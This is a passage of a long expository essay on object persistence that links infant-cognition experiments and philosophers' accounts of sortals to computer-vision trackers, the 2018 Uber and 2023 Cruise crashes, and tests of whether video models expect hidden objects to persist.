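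Later experiments with hidden objects left out the repeated showings, and young infants still looked longer at the impossible events. This is a better reply to the familiarity objection, because these infants had not been made familiar with any movement they could then prefer. Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, also found the drawbridge result at four and a half months, and in some infants a month younger.

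Psychologists still disagree about what explains these results. Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015) think that infants start with a mainly perceptual ability, which needs several cues at once and works only across short gaps, and that they gain knowledge about objects later. The best-defended hypothesis, according to *Phenomenal Expectations and the Developmental Origins of Knowledge of Objects*, is that infants use object indexes, mental tokens that point to an object much as a finger does. Neither account requires the infant to have a word for the box or any view about what kind of thing it is.

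Infants can also tell that there are two objects when both look the same. Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy*, set up two narrow screens with a gap between them. In one version, an object passed behind the first screen, crossed the gap and passed behind the second. In the other, an object went behind the first screen, nothing crossed the gap, and an identical object came out from behind the second. An adult who sees the second version concludes that there are two objects. Spelke and her colleagues then measured how long four-month-olds looked at displays of one object or two, and inferred that the infants had concluded the same. Any label based on appearance would have stayed the same throughout.

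### The duck and the ball

A difference in kind can also suggest that there are two objects. Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, tested when infants begin to use this cue. A toy duck comes out from one side of a screen and goes back, then a ball does the same on the other side, so the infant never sees both at once. The screen is then taken away, sometimes revealing only one toy. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when there was only one toy, as an adult would, but ten-month-olds showed no surprise.

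Xu and Carey explain this with the idea of a sortal, a concept that determines what counts as one thing of its kind and what counts as the same thing later. "Duck" is a sortal and "yellow" isn't, since nobody can count the yellows in a room. Xu and Carey propose that ten-month-olds have only one very general sortal, "bounded physical object", and tell such objects apart by where they are and how they move. Infants acquire sortals such as "duck" and "ball" towards the end of the first year.

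Other methods give the same ages. Xu, Carey and Welch (1999), in *Infants' ability to use object kind information for object individuation*, showed infants a cup sitting on a shoe. Ten-month-olds didn't use the difference in kind to treat these as two objects, but they did treat them as two if they saw the cup move separately from the shoe. Twelve-month-olds didn't need to see the movement. Van de Walle and colleagues (2000), in *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, found a similar change between ten and twelve months when infants searched for objects by hand. Xu, Carey and Quint (2004), in *The emergence of kind-based object individuation in infancy*, report that even twelve-month-olds make little use of differences in colour or size in this sort of task when the objects are of the same kind.

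If Xu and Carey are right, children can follow objects months before they use kinds to tell them apart, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument from flickering labels requires.

However, Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, argue that the duck task is hard because the infant has to remember a series of appearances and then compare it with a different scene, the one without the screen. They used a simpler event, in which a ball goes behind a screen and a box comes out on the other side. The screen was either wide enough to hide both at once or too narrow. The narrow version is impossible only if the ball and the box are two objects, and infants well under ten months looked longer at it. Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, reports that infants can use shape and size in this way from four and a half months. According to Wilcox and Chapa (2004),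 in *Priming infants to attend to color and pattern information*, they begin to use pattern without prompting at about seven and a half months, and colour only at eleven and a half.

These findings show that Xu and Carey's task underestimates how well ten-month-olds can use appearance to tell objects apart. They are weaker evidence that infants can tell objects apart by kind, because an infant can see that a ball and a box differ in shape without having a concept of either. The capuchin findings also challenge the view that children need words to tell objects apart by appearance or kind.

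The two sides agree that infants can use continuous movement to follow an object, and neither holds that they need a constant label for it. But the ball and box show when a label might matter. If a thing disappears from view and something of a different kind comes out, the difference is good evidence that there are two things. A system that uses this evidence could mistake one bus for two vehicles if its label changed while a lorry hid it. When the bus stays in full view, its path should be enough to show that it is one vehicle. Van de Walle and colleagues mention Gobots, toy robots that fold up into vehicles. Someone who watches one being folded from a robot into a car sees a single toy throughout.

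### Quine, Wiggins and Burge on representing a body

*Object persistence in philosophy and psychology* (2007) points out that philosophers and psychologists have reached many of the same themes, including continuous paths and survival through change. Philosophers have also asked what a creature must be able to do before we should credit it with representing a body, a solid, separate thing that lasts.

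W. V. Quine set a demanding standard in *Word and Object* (1960). A toddler who says "apple" whenever an apple is in view may be using the word as it uses "water", to say that some is present. To use "apple" as adults do, the child has to master "an apple", "another apple" and "the same apple again". This requires grasping that we can count the apples in a bowl but not the water in a lake.

An ordinary classifier uses "bus" as Quine's toddler uses "apple". The label means that there is bus in the picture, and the program has no way to express "another bus" or "the same bus". Labeling every frame correctly would not change this, so by Quine's standard a steady label is very weak evidence that a program has a concept of lasting objects.

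Quine also thought that children can't make these distinctions until they learn the parts of language that express them, such as plurals and "same". Carey (1994), in *Does learning a language require the child to reconceptualize the world?*, argues that the infant studies refute this, because babies already have the sortal "physical object". A defender of Quine could reply that looking a few seconds longer falls well short of thinking "that is the same one". This seems right, but the four-month-olds who expected two objects behind the screens were still distinguishing "the same one" from "another one" in some form, without having words for either.

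David Wiggins, in *Sameness and Substance* (1980), argues that whenever one thing is the same as another, there must be an answer to the question "the same what?" In symbols, where $F$ stands for a sortal:

$$a = b \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is some } F \text{ such that } a \text{ is the same } F \text{ as } b$$

His reason is that what a thing can survive depends on what it is. A caterpillar that turns into a butterfly is still the same insect. When a crusher turns a bus into a cube of metal, the metal survives but the bus doesn't. Leslie and Kaldy (2001) trace Xu and Carey's use of sortals back to Wiggins.

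Wiggins's thesis need not support the critic. When a system switches an object's label between "truck" and "bus", the answer to "the same what?" can still be "the same vehicle", since trucks and buses survive much the same changes. Wiggins does think that picking a thing out requires at least a rough idea of what it is, but a rough idea can include mistakes. The onlooker who took Superman for a plane was still following a solid thing moving through the air, and correctly saw it as one.

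Spelke (1990) describes a stronger view, which she associates with Wiggins and David Hume, that nobody can perceive the persistence of objects in general, only of objects of particular kinds. The drawbridge experiment is evidence against this view, because five-month-olds are unlikely to have had a concept for a yellow box with red stars on it. Xu and Carey resolve the conflict by treating "physical object" as a kind. Wiggins thought this too general to serve as a sortal, because a person asked to count the physical objects in an office wouldn't know whether to include the desk's drawers and their handles. Xu and Carey's version is narrower, because it covers only bounded things that hold together as they move, and that may be all an infant needs.

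Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), argues that philosophers such as Quine required too much of a creature before counting it as representing the world. For Burge, a creature begins to do so when its perception has constancies, which are abilities to represent a feature as the same even when the light reaching the eye differs greatly. A bus driving away casts a smaller and smaller image on the eye, but people don't see it shrink. To represent bodies, the creature must also be able to track them over time as bounded wholes. It doesn't need language or a general understanding of what makes something the same body over time.

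Green (2015), in *Structure constancy*, distinguishes a weaker and a stronger form of constancy. In the weaker form, a perceiver recovers the same property under two different conditions. In the stronger form, it also represents that the property has stayed the same. Green applies this distinction to size, shape and location, but it can be extended to labels. A classifier that outputs "bus" for a front view and again for a side view has at best the weaker form. To have the stronger form, it must relate the second view to the first, which it can't do if it keeps nothing from the first.

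### Four tests for a grasp of persistence

These experiments and arguments suggest four things that a system with a grasp of persistence should be able to do:

- It keeps one record for an object whose appearance, or apparent kind, changes along a continuous path, as Flombaum's monkeys seemed to do with the fruit.
- It keeps separate records for two objects that look alike, as four-month-olds did when nothing crossed the gap between the screens.
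- It lets a hidden object affect what it expects or does while the object is out of sight, as five-month-olds did with the box.
- It keeps what it has learned about an object attached to that object when the object moves, as the students did with the letters and squares.

Researchers can give all four tests to a machine, and some have built versions of the infant tests for models trained on video. None of the tests requires the right label. The first changes the object's appearance by design, which makes a change of label likely, so a system that could follow only things with steady labels would fail it. The five-month-olds passed the third test without any label for the box, so a steady label is not necessary for seeing one lasting object.

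Nor is it sufficient. A single-image classifier that reports "bus" correctly in every frame still fails all four tests, because it keeps no records.

People can also fail to notice when one person replaces another. In an experiment by Simons and Levin (1998), a man stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. While they were talking, two people carrying a door walked between them, and a different man took the first man's place behind it. About half of the pedestrians went on giving directions without noticing. They could have correctly described the person in front of them as "a man asking the way" throughout, although there had been two men.

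## What does a tracker add, and what follows when an object's history is dropped?

A single-image classifier stores nothing from one frame to the next, so it cannot follow an object. Engineers usually solve this without changing the network, by running a detector on every frame and using a tracker to link the detected boxes across frames. This method, called tracking by detection, needs surprisingly little information about the objects.

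### How a tracker links boxes

Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, describe a very plain tracker called SORT. For each object, it stores seven numbers:

$$\mathbf{x} = [u,\; v,\; s,\; r,\; \dot{u},\; \dot{v},\; \dot{s}]$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the horizontal and vertical positions of the box's centre, $s$ is the box's area, and $r$ is the ratio of its width to its height. The dotted symbols are the speeds at which $u$, $v$ and $s$ change. None of the seven numbers describes what the object is or what it looks like.

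Suppose the box around a bus spans pixels 100 to 300 from left to right and has been moving right by 10 pixels per frame. SORT first predicts that it will span 110 to 310 in the next frame. The detector then draws its boxes on that frame, and SORT measures how much each one overlaps each prediction:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area inside both boxes}}{\text{area inside at least one of them}}$$

IoU stands for intersection over union. If the detector draws the bus's box from pixel 112 to pixel 312, and the top and bottom edges match the prediction, the two boxes share 198 pixels of a combined width of 202, so the IoU is 0.98. The box around a van further down the road doesn't overlap the prediction, so its IoU is 0.

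SORT then pairs boxes with predictions so that the total overlap is as large as possible. Taking the best pair first can produce wrong matches. Suppose two cars in a queue both pull away faster than predicted. The rear car's new box has an IoU of 0.5 with its own prediction but 0.6 with the front car's. The front car's new box has an IoU of 0.5 with its own prediction and almost 0 with the rear car's. A program that took the 0.6 pair first would give the front car's number to the rear car. SORT matches each car to its own prediction because that gives a total of 1.0 rather than about 0.6. It also rejects any pair whose overlap falls below a minimum.

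A matched object keeps its identity number. SORT corrects its position and speed with a Kalman filter, a standard method that averages a prediction and a measurement, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. A box that matches nothing starts a new track, which must match again in the following frames before SORT accepts it. If a track has no matching box, SORT moves it forward at its last known speed and deletes it after a set number of missed frames.

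*Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey of the field, sets out this whole loop in 30 lines of pseudocode, none of which uses the object's label. If a detector calls a vehicle "truck" in one frame and "bus" in the next, the change of label doesn't affect how much the boxes overlap, so the vehicle keeps its number.

The label can still affect tracking earlier, when boxes are selected for the tracker. Bewley and colleagues wanted to follow pedestrians, so they passed SORT only the boxes that the detector labelled as people with a probability above 50 per cent. If the detector had briefly labelled a person as something else, SORT would not have received that box. To keep a vehicle's number the same when its label changes, an engineer has to pass on the boxes for every kind of vehicle and allow boxes with different labels to be matched.

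A track can also break while the label stays steady. Bewley and colleagues set the limit on missed frames to one, partly because assuming constant speed predicts real motion poorly. A bus that passed behind a lorry would therefore lose its record almost at once and get a new number when it reappeared, even though the detector had called it a bus every time it was visible.

*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) describes a successor that can tolerate longer gaps between matches. It counts the frames since each track's last match and deletes the track when the count passes a maximum. It also compares the objects' appearance, which helps when a box reappears some distance from where it vanished.

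SORT was simple but accurate for its time. It ran at 260 frames per second. On 11 test videos, its overall accuracy was slightly higher than the best of four other trackers that worked without looking ahead. But it gave one person's number to someone else 1,001 times, more often than any of those four did. Much of its accuracy came from the detector. In a separate test, replacing an older detector with a neural network raised SORT's accuracy score from 15.1 to 34.0.

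### Combining several labels for one vehicle

Once a tracker has linked the boxes, the system can combine the labels from different frames. Suppose that, before the first frame, a vehicle is equally likely to be a truck or a bus. The detector labels either kind correctly 70 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the other label. Over five frames, its labels are truck, truck, bus, truck, truck.

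If the vehicle is a truck, the detector was right four times and wrong once, and the probability of this sequence is

$$0.7^4 \times 0.3 \approx 0.0720$$

If it is a bus, the detector was wrong four times and right once:

$$0.3^4 \times 0.7 \approx 0.0057$$

The reports are about 12.7 times as likely if the vehicle is a truck, so the probability of a truck is $12.7 / 13.7$, or about 0.93. A quicker way to get there is to notice that each "truck" multiplies the odds of a truck by 7/3, and each "bus" divides them by the same amount. The one "bus" cancels one "truck", which leaves three:

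$$\left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^{4-1} \approx 12.7$$

The detector still gives the wrong label in three frames out of ten, but the system as a whole is more reliable because it treats the five frames as five views of one vehicle. If the "bus" label had come from a different vehicle, there would have been no reason to count it against "truck". The system must therefore decide which boxes belong to the same vehicle before it combines their labels. If the tracker swaps two vehicles' numbers, the system will count labels from one vehicle as evidence about the other.

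However, 0.93 is too high, because the calculation assumes that the detector's errors are independent. In real video, whatever causes an error in one frame, such as an awkward angle or glare on the windscreen, is usually still there in the next, so the second "truck" adds little evidence to the first. A rough correction is to count each unbroken run of the same label as one observation. The sequence then becomes truck, bus, truck. The "bus" cancels one "truck", and the probability falls to 0.70, the same as for a single frame.

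The problem gets worse as the video gets longer. If a bus turning a corner looks like a truck from that angle for one second, a detector running at 30 frames per second may report "truck" 30 times in a row. The same calculation would then give odds of about 100 billion to one in favor of the wrong answer. More frames help only if they show the vehicle under different conditions.

### Locking the label

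Some systems count votes, which is simpler than using probabilities. Roboflow's *Track Class Lock* explains how a program can do this to stop a label like the bottle's from flickering. In each frame, the detector's label gets one vote if the detector is confident enough. Once a label has enough votes and a large enough lead over the runner-up, the program locks it and writes it into every later frame of that track.

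The user chooses how many votes a label needs to lock and how large its lead must be. If a label needs four votes and a lead of three, the sequence truck, truck, bus, truck, truck locks on "truck" at the fifth frame, with four votes to one. At 30 frames per second, this takes a sixth of a second. If the two labels alternate, neither leads by more than one vote, so the label never locks. Raising the numbers makes a wrong lock less likely but leaves the flicker on the screen for longer.

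A locked label can still be wrong. It changes only when another label appears in a set number of confident frames in a row, and a single confident frame with a different label resets the count. If that number is ten, a vehicle locked as "truck" keeps that label even after nine consecutive frames of "bus". This is useful if the nine frames were mistaken, but it delays the correction if they were right.

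The program displays the average confidence of the votes it has counted, so thirty similar frames don't raise that figure towards certainty the way they would in the calculation above. But neither method can distinguish thirty separate pieces of evidence from one mistake that the detector repeats thirty times.

If a tracker loses an object and a new track soon starts in nearly the same place, the new track gets the old one's votes and locked label. This covers the common case in which something briefly hides a vehicle and the tracker gives the vehicle a new number. But the program checks only the time and the overlap between the boxes, so if a bus leaves a parking space and a van quickly takes it, the van could get the label "bus".

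The computer keeps all of this information in its working memory, outside the network. If different server processes handled successive frames, the detector would work exactly as before, but Roboflow warns that the votes would reset between frames and the output would become meaningless.

### Memory in SAM 2 and SAM 3

In newer systems, the network itself uses the memory. Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues (2024), in *SAM 2*, describe a model from Meta that follows whatever a user clicks on. If a user clicks on a bus in the first frame, the model outlines it in each later frame. The model has no list of categories, so it can follow the bus without naming it. Its training videos included parts of things, such as a person's hat, as well as whole objects.

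SAM 2 keeps a memory bank for each object. By default, the bank holds the frame in which the user clicked and the six most recent frames, stored as compressed maps of image features combined with the model's outline of the object. It also holds object pointers, which are short lists of numbers that summarise the object. *3AM* (2026), which builds on an updated version of SAM 2, gives a maximum of 16 pointers. When a new frame arrives, the network compares it with everything in the bank, draws the new outline, and adds the result to the bank.

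The pointers seem to matter more than a few extra frames. Ravi and colleagues scored versions of the model on how well their outlines matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. On Meta's own test videos, storing eight recent frames instead of four raised the score only from 68.6 to 69.0, whereas removing the pointers lowered it from 68.3 to 64.5. On a collection of longer videos, removing the pointers lowered the score from 71.6 to 67.0. The pointers made almost no difference to the average score across nine other collections.

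SAM 2 also estimates whether the object is visible. If a lorry hides the bus, the model can leave out the outline and mark the object as hidden in its memory of that frame. The six recent frames in memory cover only a fifth of a second at 30 frames per second, so if the bus stays hidden for longer, they would all show the lorry. The first frame would still show the bus, and some of the pointers might still describe it, but the lack of recent views may partly explain why SAM 2 can lose objects that stay hidden for long.

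The model also has trouble with objects that look alike, such as identical juggling balls. Ravi and colleagues tried to prepare it for this by tiling four copies of the same video into a grid in a tenth of training cases and training it to follow an object in just one copy. The copies looked the same, so the model had to rely on cues such as movement. It still makes these errors, and Ravi and colleagues suggest that representing motion more explicitly could reduce them. The model also handles each object separately, so its memory of one ball contains no information about where it has located the others.

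In *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), a user types a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", and the model finds and follows everything that fits. Its detector and tracker share the first stage of image processing but are otherwise separate. The detector should respond in the same way to every school bus, while the tracker has to tell one school bus from another. These aims conflict, so Carion and colleagues separated the two.

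In such a system, a flickering label appears as a detector that finds "a bus" in some frames and not in others. SAM 3 handles this with a running score. In each frame, a track gains a point if its outline overlaps something that the detector has found, and loses a point if not. For a track $i$ between frames $t$ and $t'$, the score is

$$S_i(t,t') = \sum_{\tau=t}^{t'} \Delta_i(\tau), \qquad \Delta_i(\tau) = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

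The model waits 15 frames, about half a second, before it shows a result, and it removes a new track if the score over that window is below zero. The window contains 16 frames, counting the first. If the detector recognises a vehicle as a bus in 10 of them, the score is $10 - 6 = 4$, and the model keeps the track.

If a track's score over its whole lifetime later falls below zero, SAM 3 stops showing the object but keeps its record in case the detector detects it again. Carion and colleagues give the example of someone who enters the picture hands first, before the detector can classify the person as a man or a woman. The model can therefore hide an object because its category is uncertain, while still tracking it.

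The detector also helps correct the tracker. Every 16 frames, if both are confident and their outlines agree closely, SAM 3 restarts the tracker from the detector's outline. It also keeps in memory only frames that clearly show the object, which should make the memory less likely to fill with pictures of a lorry. An update, Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026), can process up to 16 objects in one pass. Meta says that, unlike SAM 2, it tracks them jointly with a shared memory.

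### The Uber crash in Tempe

In these systems, a change of label usually has no effect on the track or, at worst, hides it from the user. But in the software of an Uber test car in 2018, when an object's label changed, the part that predicted the object's path stopped using the movement it had already recorded.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

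The car located objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The system then labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. The usual goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. The system assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as standing still.

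When the label changed, the earlier positions no longer counted. The system had to start again with only the new label and the current position. This is what it did as the woman crossed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
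| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The woman was crossing from the car's left to its right. At an ordinary walking pace of about 1.4 metres per second, she would have covered some six metres between the time the system first detected her and the time it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. That movement was the best evidence of where she was going, but each time the system changed her label, it left her earlier movement out of its prediction.

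The entry at 1.5 seconds shows the harm this could do. The system had just labelled her "other", so it predicted that she would stay where she was and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, and three-tenths of a second later the system could no longer steer around her.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its final report on the crash, states that the system "continued to track the pedestrian until the crash", and also that with each change of label it "perceived the pedestrian as a new object". Both statements can be true if they describe different parts of the software. The sensors kept detecting her and the system kept updating her position, but after each label change the part that predicted her path treated her as if she had just appeared.

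Losing her history was only one reason for the bad predictions. The NTSB's table lists only changes, so the label apparently stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact. During that second, the system could use her recent positions, but it still predicted that she would move along the lane to the left. It seems to have given more weight to the goal it assigned to a "bicycle" than to her actual movement.

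The label "pedestrian" would not necessarily have fixed this either. Uber's software didn't assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's speed and direction, but only if it kept labelling the person as a pedestrian, and it never gave this woman that label.

Other decisions made the crash harder to avoid. Because Uber was worried about false alarms, it had programmed the system to wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency that called for hard braking. Uber expected the human operator to take over, but the system gave her no warning when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the braking that Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision. The software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned to slow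 down gradually. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo's simulations suggested that its braking system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the impaired pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient supervision of self-driving tests.

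Uber later changed its software to keep using all of an object's earlier positions after its label changed. The revised software also allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, removed the one-second delay, and let the car brake to reduce the force of a crash. When Uber replayed the sensor data through the September 2018 version, the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

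This result comes from Uber itself, and it doesn't show how much the change to the history rule helped, because the new software included several other changes. The new software also labelled the woman correctly, so even the old rule might have kept her history. But the rule change shows that discarding the record of her movement was a design choice. A system can give one object several labels and still use everything it has recorded about how that object moved.

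A change of label is not a good reason to discard the past positions of an object that stays in view and follows a continuous path. An onlooker who first takes a distant figure for a cyclist, and then sees a woman pushing a bicycle, does not forget which way she was going. The original rule may still have had a sensible purpose. A new label can mean that the software has mixed up two objects, in which case the old positions would mislead it, and a switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle" might also mean that the old assumptions about movement no longer apply.

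### The hidden front of a bus

A car can also rely too much on something it has recorded. On 23 March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which had two sections connected by a flexible joint. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the car's sensors detected both sections as the bus pulled out from a stop ahead of it. The rear section then hid the front one, and within a few seconds the bus slowed down.

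The software had recorded that the bus had a front section and that the rear would follow it. It predicted that the hidden front would keep moving, and therefore that the rear would too, even though the car could see the rear slowing down. According to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*, the car responded to its prediction about the front instead of what the rear was doing. It braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 miles per hour, but nobody was hurt.

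Cruise corrected the software within two days and later filed a recall covering 300 driving systems. The company reported no other collision from this cause in more than a million driverless miles, and said its own simulations suggested that the error was very rare.

Uber's car failed to use its record of a person who was in view. Cruise's car relied on its record of the hidden front section of a bus and gave too little weight to the rear section, which was visible ahead of it. A system that keeps a record of a hidden object therefore also has to revise its prediction when visible evidence contradicts it. A rear section that is slowing down is strong evidence that the front section attached to it is slowing too.

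After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in October of the same year, Guidehouse Insights criticized the software for seeming to lack object permanence completely. The bus crash makes "completely" hard to defend. In March, about six months earlier, Cruise's software had kept predicting the movement of something hidden, and the car braked late as a result. The October car may have been running a different version, though, and following a person is a different task from following a bus.

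### Is a tracker's memory a concept of persistence?

The case that trackers represent lasting objects begins with their errors. Each time SORT transferred an identity number, its record of one person ended up attached to another. A single-image classifier can't make this mistake, because it has no record of anyone in particular. The bus crash is a clearer example. Something in Cruise's software stood for the front of one particular bus, and the software used it to predict, wrongly, how that bus would move, which is all that representing one lasting object requires.

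Trackers can also do some of what psychologists look for in infants, monkeys and adults. A tracker can keep one record for an object while its label changes, keep separate records for two buses that look the same, and keep information about each bus in the right record as it moves. Whether a hidden object still affects the system's predictions depends on the design. SORT drops a hidden object after one missed frame, while Cruise's software kept predicting where the hidden front of the bus would go.

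Engineers wrote the tracker's rules, but that doesn't show that tracking is only bookkeeping, because the origin of an ability doesn't settle whether it involves representing anything. If infants are born able to follow objects, they didn't work out the rules for themselves either. The case for calling it bookkeeping is also weaker for SAM 2, because engineers gave it a memory bank but training shaped what the network stores there and how it uses it.

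The limits of these records are a better reason for doubt. SORT predicts each object's movement separately, so a predicted bus can pass straight through a predicted lorry, whereas the five-month-olds who watched the drawbridge expected the hidden box to block the screen. Uber's car also did not use its record of the woman's movement where it mattered most, in predicting her path. Someone who knows that the person in the road is the same one who was there a second ago can use this to predict her path, decide whether to brake and describe what happened.

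Trackers with a maximum age also treat hidden objects the same as objects that have left. If the limit is 30 frames, or one second, and a lorry hides a bus for two seconds, the tracker deletes the bus while it is still hidden, as it would if the bus had driven out of the picture. Such a tracker represents a particular bus as lasting, but only briefly, and it has no general expectation that things go on existing out of sight. Raising the limit to 300 frames would not supply one, because the tracker would then keep any missing bus for ten seconds, whether it was hidden or had driven away.

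## Do models trained on video expect hidden objects to go on existing?

A tracker keeps records of objects because engineers programmed it to. A video world model learns only to predict missing parts of videos, so it would have to learn any expectation about hidden objects from the videos.

Expecting a hidden object to persist is a separate ability from tracking a visible one or identifying which of two similar objects has reappeared. Most current models track visible objects well, but they often lose hidden ones and confuse similar ones.

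*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes earlier systems that could continue to represent hidden objects because of how their designers had built or trained them. ADEPT (2019) has a built-in record of each object's probable state, which it keeps while the object is hidden. PLATO (2022) learned to detect impossible events, but from input already divided into objects. Researchers trained OPNet (2020) specifically to track completely hidden objects. None of these systems shows whether a model can learn from ordinary video to expect hidden objects to go on existing.

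### Prediction error as a measure of surprise

To adapt the violation-of-expectation test to video models, researchers measure how wrong a model's predictions are instead of how long an infant looks.

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, did this with V-JEPA, a model from Meta with two networks. The encoder turns a video into a list of numbers for each small patch, and the predictor estimates those numbers for missing patches. Because it predicts these numbers rather than pixels, the model can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree.

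During the test, V-JEPA receives some frames of a video and predicts the representation of the next ones. The encoder then processes the frames that actually follow. The model's surprise at time $t$ is the distance between the prediction $\hat{z}_t$ and the encoder's result $z_t$:

$$\text{surprise}_t = \lVert \hat{z}_t - z_t \rVert$$

A single surprise score means little, because a busy street is harder to predict than an empty room. The researchers therefore use pairs of videos that differ in a single event. For example, a ball may roll behind a screen in both videos but never come out in one of them. The model passes if its average surprise is higher for the impossible video, so guessing would give a pass rate of 50 per cent. Scores of 0.40 for the possible video and 0.41 for the impossible one count as a pass, and so do scores of 0.40 and 0.80. The pass rate therefore measures how often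 the impossible video gets the higher score, but not how much higher it is.

V-JEPA chose correctly in 98 per cent of pairs on IntPhys, a test with simple computer-generated scenes. On two other collections, GRASP and InfLevel-lab, it scored 66 and 62 per cent. Garrido and colleagues also tested object permanence separately with a smaller version of the model, which scored 86, 71 and 72 per cent on the three collections. Untrained copies of the network scored between 51 and 54. On several other properties, the researchers found no significant advantage over untrained networks on GRASP or InfLevel-lab. These included solidity, the expectation that solid things can't pass through each other, which the infants who watched the drawbridge needed as well as object permanence.

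Even a model trained on only a week of video did better than chance. Garrido and colleagues take this as evidence that a system can learn how objects behave without having that knowledge built in. But the results are a best case, because for each model and property the researchers used the number of input frames that gave the highest score.

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test. Its scenes look realistic, with shadows and complicated backgrounds, and something is always out of sight for a while, sometimes because the camera turns away. Each scene comes as four videos. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path with or without a brick obstacle, and either rolls straight on or changes direction. Rolling straight on is possible only without the obstacle, so a model can't pass by always rating the same movement as less plausible.

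| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-Predict1 (NVIDIA) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | – | 96.4% | 92.4% |

Even the models' best scores from about a dozen runs on the main set are close to the 50 per cent that guessing would give. V-JEPA's near-perfect record in simple scenes evidently didn't carry over to realistic ones. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

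A model may score low on IntPhys 2 because it does not expect the hidden object to persist, or because it does but errors about shadows and camera movement obscure the effect on its total error. Xie and Alanwar met the same difficulty when they showed V-JEPA 2 films of magic tricks. Its prediction error followed the amount of movement in the picture and, beyond that, had no connection with the moments people had rated as surprising.

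### A hidden ball in two possible worlds

Xie and Alanwar therefore examined only the model's prediction for the hidden region. They tested three sizes of V-JEPA 2 (ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g, from smallest to largest) without changing the weights Meta had released.

In each computer-drawn scene, a ball moves at a steady speed along a row while up to four rectangles move elsewhere. At a certain moment the scene splits into two versions. The ball keeps going in one and vanishes in the other. The versions match pixel for pixel except in the strip along which the ball travels. The test then has four steps:

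1. The encoder processes the scene without the strip from the moment of the split onwards. It does receive the half-second before the split, when the ball was visible.
2. The predictor fills in a representation of the missing strip.
3. The encoder processes both complete versions, which gives one representation of the strip with the ball and one without it.
4. The researchers check which of these the prediction is closer to, at the place where the ball should be.

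The model's input is identical for both versions, so only what it received before the split can make its prediction closer to the version with the ball. The researchers repeat this for 60 scenes and report the share in which this happens.

A model with no memory would probably fill the strip with background, which is closer to the empty version, so it would not score 50 per cent here. To find the right baseline, Xie and Alanwar ran the same scenes without ever drawing a ball.

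| | Moving ball, first step | Moving ball, after 0.27 s | Moving ball, after 0.53 s | Stationary ball, average from 0.53 s on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 58% | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| ViT-H | 92% | 0% | 18% | 41% |
| ViT-g | 98% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| ViT-H, no ball drawn | 30% | 0% | 2% | 7% at most |

With a moving ball, ViT-H fell from 92 per cent to zero in one step of two frames, and the larger ViT-g did little better. A stationary ball should be easier, since the model doesn't have to work out where it has gone, but ViT-H kept it in 41 per cent of scenes on average. A program that copied its last view of the ball would have scored 97 or 98 per cent.

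The fall to zero looks more dramatic than the change behind it. Xie and Alanwar also measured how much closer the prediction was to one version than to the other:

$$e = \frac{d_{\text{absent}} - d_{\text{present}}}{d_{\text{between}}}$$

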